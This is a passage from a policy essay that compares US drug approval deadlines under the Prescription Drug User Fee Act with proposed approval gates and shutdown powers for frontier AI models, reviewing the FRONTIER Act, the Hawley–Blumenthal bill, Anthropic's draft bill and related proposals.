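American drug approval provides the best evidence on what happens when a regulator stops letting applications wait. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charged companies fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA committed to act on 90% of standard applications within twelve months and 90% of priority ones within six. Refusing a drug counted as acting on it, so the deadlines did not oblige the FDA to approve anything.

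The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). The deadlines may explain only part of this drop. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues found that review times depended on the FDA's funding for staff, regardless of whether the money came from companies or taxpayers.

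It is harder to tell whether speed made drugs less safe. The General Accounting Office found that 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the law later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% in the eight years after it. That difference, about one drug in 270, could easily be chance. The drugs and the systems for detecting side effects also changed over those years.

A comparison among drugs approved under the same law is more worrying. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety withdrawals and severe warnings than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of this finding. Difficult cases may also take up all the available time, and those drugs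 might have had safety problems on any schedule.

The faster reviews probably did more good than harm. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) valued quicker access at 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper bound for the years lost to drugs that later left the market was 56,000. But the paper calculated the benefit by converting an estimated economic gain into years of life, not by counting patients who lived longer.

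The same trade-off could be worse for AI. In the AI-like example with a d′ of 3, the gate misses about 0.24% of harmful models. If reviewers rushing to meet a deadline missed twice as many, the expected loss would rise by 0.12 per model. The deadline would have to cut the loss from wrongful blocks by about 29% to offset that.

This favours paying for more reviewers before tightening the deadlines. If the model may go on sale automatically when officials miss a deadline, slow reviews cause wrongful releases. A safer rule would keep the model off the market, make officials explain the delay in public, and let a court order them to decide.

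### Rivals and open models

Blocking a model protects people only until an equally dangerous one is available elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. These figures are nearly a year old and measure general ability, so the current lag in hacking or biology may be different. The AI Futures Project's estimate in Gan's scenario is 12 months, but it is for much stronger future models.

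When the possible loss is very large, a country can gain by blocking its own companies even if rivals would cause most of the harm anyway. In the AI-like example, an authority without a test should block a model if this prevents a loss of more than 19. If the total loss is 1,000, the block is worthwhile even when rivals would still cause 98% of it, because the block prevents a loss of 20. If the total loss is only 100, the block has to prevent more than 19% of it.

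The block could increase the harm if it let a less careful developer take the lead, or if it took a tool away from defenders while attackers used an open model. A higher estimate of the total loss would then strengthen the case against the block.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that loose rules in one country may attract laboratories and data centres from others. They consider common minimum rules far more important for AI than for medicines, because harm from AI could spread widely across borders. They also give two reasons for hope. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice an undeclared project. And in medicine, Europe's rules were once weaker than America's, but Europe moved towards the American standard without America having to lower its own.

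The case for a block also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. An authority therefore has more reason to insist on tests before an open release, even though a rival's open model may make the block short-lived.

### Where a drug-style gate fits AI badly

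Carpenter and Ezell mainly ask whether the FDA's method would work for AI at all. They define approval regulation as required tests combined with a veto. A firm must test its product before going further, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. The veto makes firms test more than they otherwise would. A firm that expects to bring many more products to the regulator also has a reason to behave well.

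Product approval depends on conditions that took most of a century to develop in medicine, including a clearly defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, but an AI developer's customers can retrain a model or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. A regulator then has to decide whether the result is a new product and whether the old test results still apply. Requiring new approval for every small change would lead to a lot of repeated review, but never requiring it would let a company get a harmless version approved and then change it.

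A regulator also has to know what companies are doing. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that frontier AI companies face nothing similar. Even the FDA has trouble getting the tests it asks for. Companies promised to carry out 85 studies after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those promises. An AI regulator that allowed a model to be released early in return for a promise of later tests would need a way to enforce that promise.

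Tests are also limited because people mostly look for dangers they have already thought of. Regulators stress-tested financial institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices, and red-teaming has the same weakness. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe perhaps the most important obstacle, along with the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions.

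Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval gate for AI. America's drug law of 1906 only let officials inspect medicines and remove them once they were on sale. Officials gained the power to block a drug before sale in 1938, and a requirement to prove that drugs work followed in 1962. AI regulators could similarly use reporting rules to learn what to measure before they gain the power to block a release. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe enough catastrophe under this plan might leave no good way to recover.

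### Three American designs

Congress had passed none of the bills described here by the end of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Three proposals differ most clearly in how they would stop a model. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic wrote the third, a draft described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

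| Proposal | Grounds for stopping a model | Who decides | Time limits and appeal | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer has not joined a testing programme or handed over requested material | No separate decision: release is illegal until the developer complies | None in the bill | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then 90 days at a time; hearing and court review | Introduced in July 2026, under revision |
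| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A judge decides before the model has to stop | Shown to lawmakers by October 2026 |

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Senate bill would come closest to requiring approval before release, because nobody could deploy an advanced model without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The developer would have to give the department its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) on request. Anyone who broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day.

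But a developer that cooperates may release its model whatever the tests find. The programme would give the company a report on the risks, and the bill sets no pass mark. The bill could therefore block a harmless model because its developer didn't cooperate, while letting a cooperative developer sell a dangerous one. Such a block meets the test for being baseless, because the decision would be the same if the evidence on risk were reversed.

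One defence of the bill is its stated purpose, which is to provide Congress with data. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As Carpenter and Ezell suggest, a temporary rule of this kind may be justified by what officials learn from it. A time limit on requests would still improve it, because the department could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, and the company would have no special procedure for appealing.

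The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracker page *S. 2938* still listed the bill's September 2025 referral to a Senate committee as the latest action. A draft from Sen. Blackburn's office has sections on compulsory participation and the evaluation programme with the same titles as the bill's.

### The FRONTIER Act

The House bill would let companies release models without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover training and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to models that are dangerous before anyone sells them. It could also apply only to certain users or uses, which would preserve more of a model's benefits than suspending it entirely.

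The bill avoids several features of gridlock. The Secretary's first, provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. If a company applied to have an order lifted, the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

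The renewal rule is especially useful against baseless blocks. In Europe, an application can stay blocked because officials do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a block would end unless officials showed every three months that the danger still existed. However, a dangerous model could be released because an overworked office missed the deadline.

Companies would have less protection in the first weeks. A company could ask for a hearing within ten days and see the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. But the Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, and no court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The June suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a similar one could end before a court reviewed the evidence. Anthropic would at least have received reasons for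 the suspension and conditions for lifting it.

The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would only partly close the improvised legal route used in June, because officials could still cite another reason, such as export control.

The standard for outside assessments is close to the rule from decision theory. The largest developers would have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions are good enough. They are if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. But a model that failed this standard could stay on sale, because an emergency order also requires the danger to be imminent.

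Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close such gaps earlier. Trahan proposed a remedy on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her revision would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards and would let stronger state laws survive, but that she had not yet released the full text.

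The bill's scope could become too narrow. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a power to raise that threshold, but the bill's text gives officials no power to lower it. If better methods made a dangerous model possible with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

The bill also excludes dangers from information, but only if people can already find it somewhere other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's main argument in June, that weaker models could do the same work, would not fit this exclusion, although the company could still argue that its own model did not materially contribute to the danger. Without that condition, each developer could excuse its model by pointing to the others, but the condition may lead to blocks that prevent very little harm.

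Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft and the meaning of "imminent"

Anthropic's draft sets similar limits on the kind and size of harm, but it would not let the Commerce Department stop a model by itself. Business Today reports that the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, even after finding an imminent risk. Other agencies could not stop a model at all. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

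Having to persuade a judge would make it harder for an administration to act on a grudge, as some people suspected it of doing in June. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in this safeguard. But a dangerous model could keep running while officials prepared their case. Judges can act within a day in an emergency, but they would probably be slower when the evidence was technical and disputed. The FRONTIER Act lets officials stop the model first and argue afterwards, which suits irreversible harm better. Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

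Both proposals depend on what courts take "imminent" to mean. If it means that a catastrophe is more likely than not, the law in effect treats a wrongful release as no worse than a wrongful block. If a wrongful release is a thousand times as bad, the authority should act at a probability of about 0.1%. The FRONTIER Act's wording may allow this, because it refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" that is present or impending, and even a small chance of a terrible event may be material. Lawmakers could settle the question by writing a probability into the law, or at least by stating that the required probability falls as the possible harm grows.

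The threshold of $1 billion or 50 people keeps minor harms out of the procedure, but it gives officials no reason to be stricter about the worst harms, because it puts a costly computer failure in the same category as the death of millions.

### Shutdown powers and a permanent ban

The AI Kill Switch Act has a more serious problem of scope. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied. A system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year, a requirement that, read literally, would exclude a completely new system.

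Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a much broader bill. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities. In the formula, the bill would set r to 1 for a whole class of systems. This is the right choice if p and L are high enough and no test is good enough. Making the ban permanent is harder to defend, because a better test could make some of those systems safe to release, but releasing them would require a new law.

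The senators leading talks on an AI bill, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have considered letting the government block AI releases, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the tests.

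### Building capacity before a gate

Winter and Bullock's plan to build up the government's expertise and legal powers before imposing heavy rules avoids baseless blocks for now because it blocks hardly anything. The plan would be a serious mistake if current models already had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it is the right policy if their chance is below the threshold for blocking without a test. In either case, the government would need experts to notice when a model crosses that threshold.

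The record of drug reviews supports spending on staff, which seems to have shortened the wait no matter who paid for it. A government could also combine the two approaches by adopting emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act now and requiring prior approval only for models above a certain level of capability. Officials would then have a way to stop a dangerous model while they learned how to test models.

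The supply of qualified assessors could still be a bottleneck. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual report to Congress on how many licensed organisations there are and whether they can meet demand. If there were too few, assessments under that bill would arrive after companies had already released their models. If models needed approval before release, the same shortage would delay harmless models for reasons unrelated to safety.
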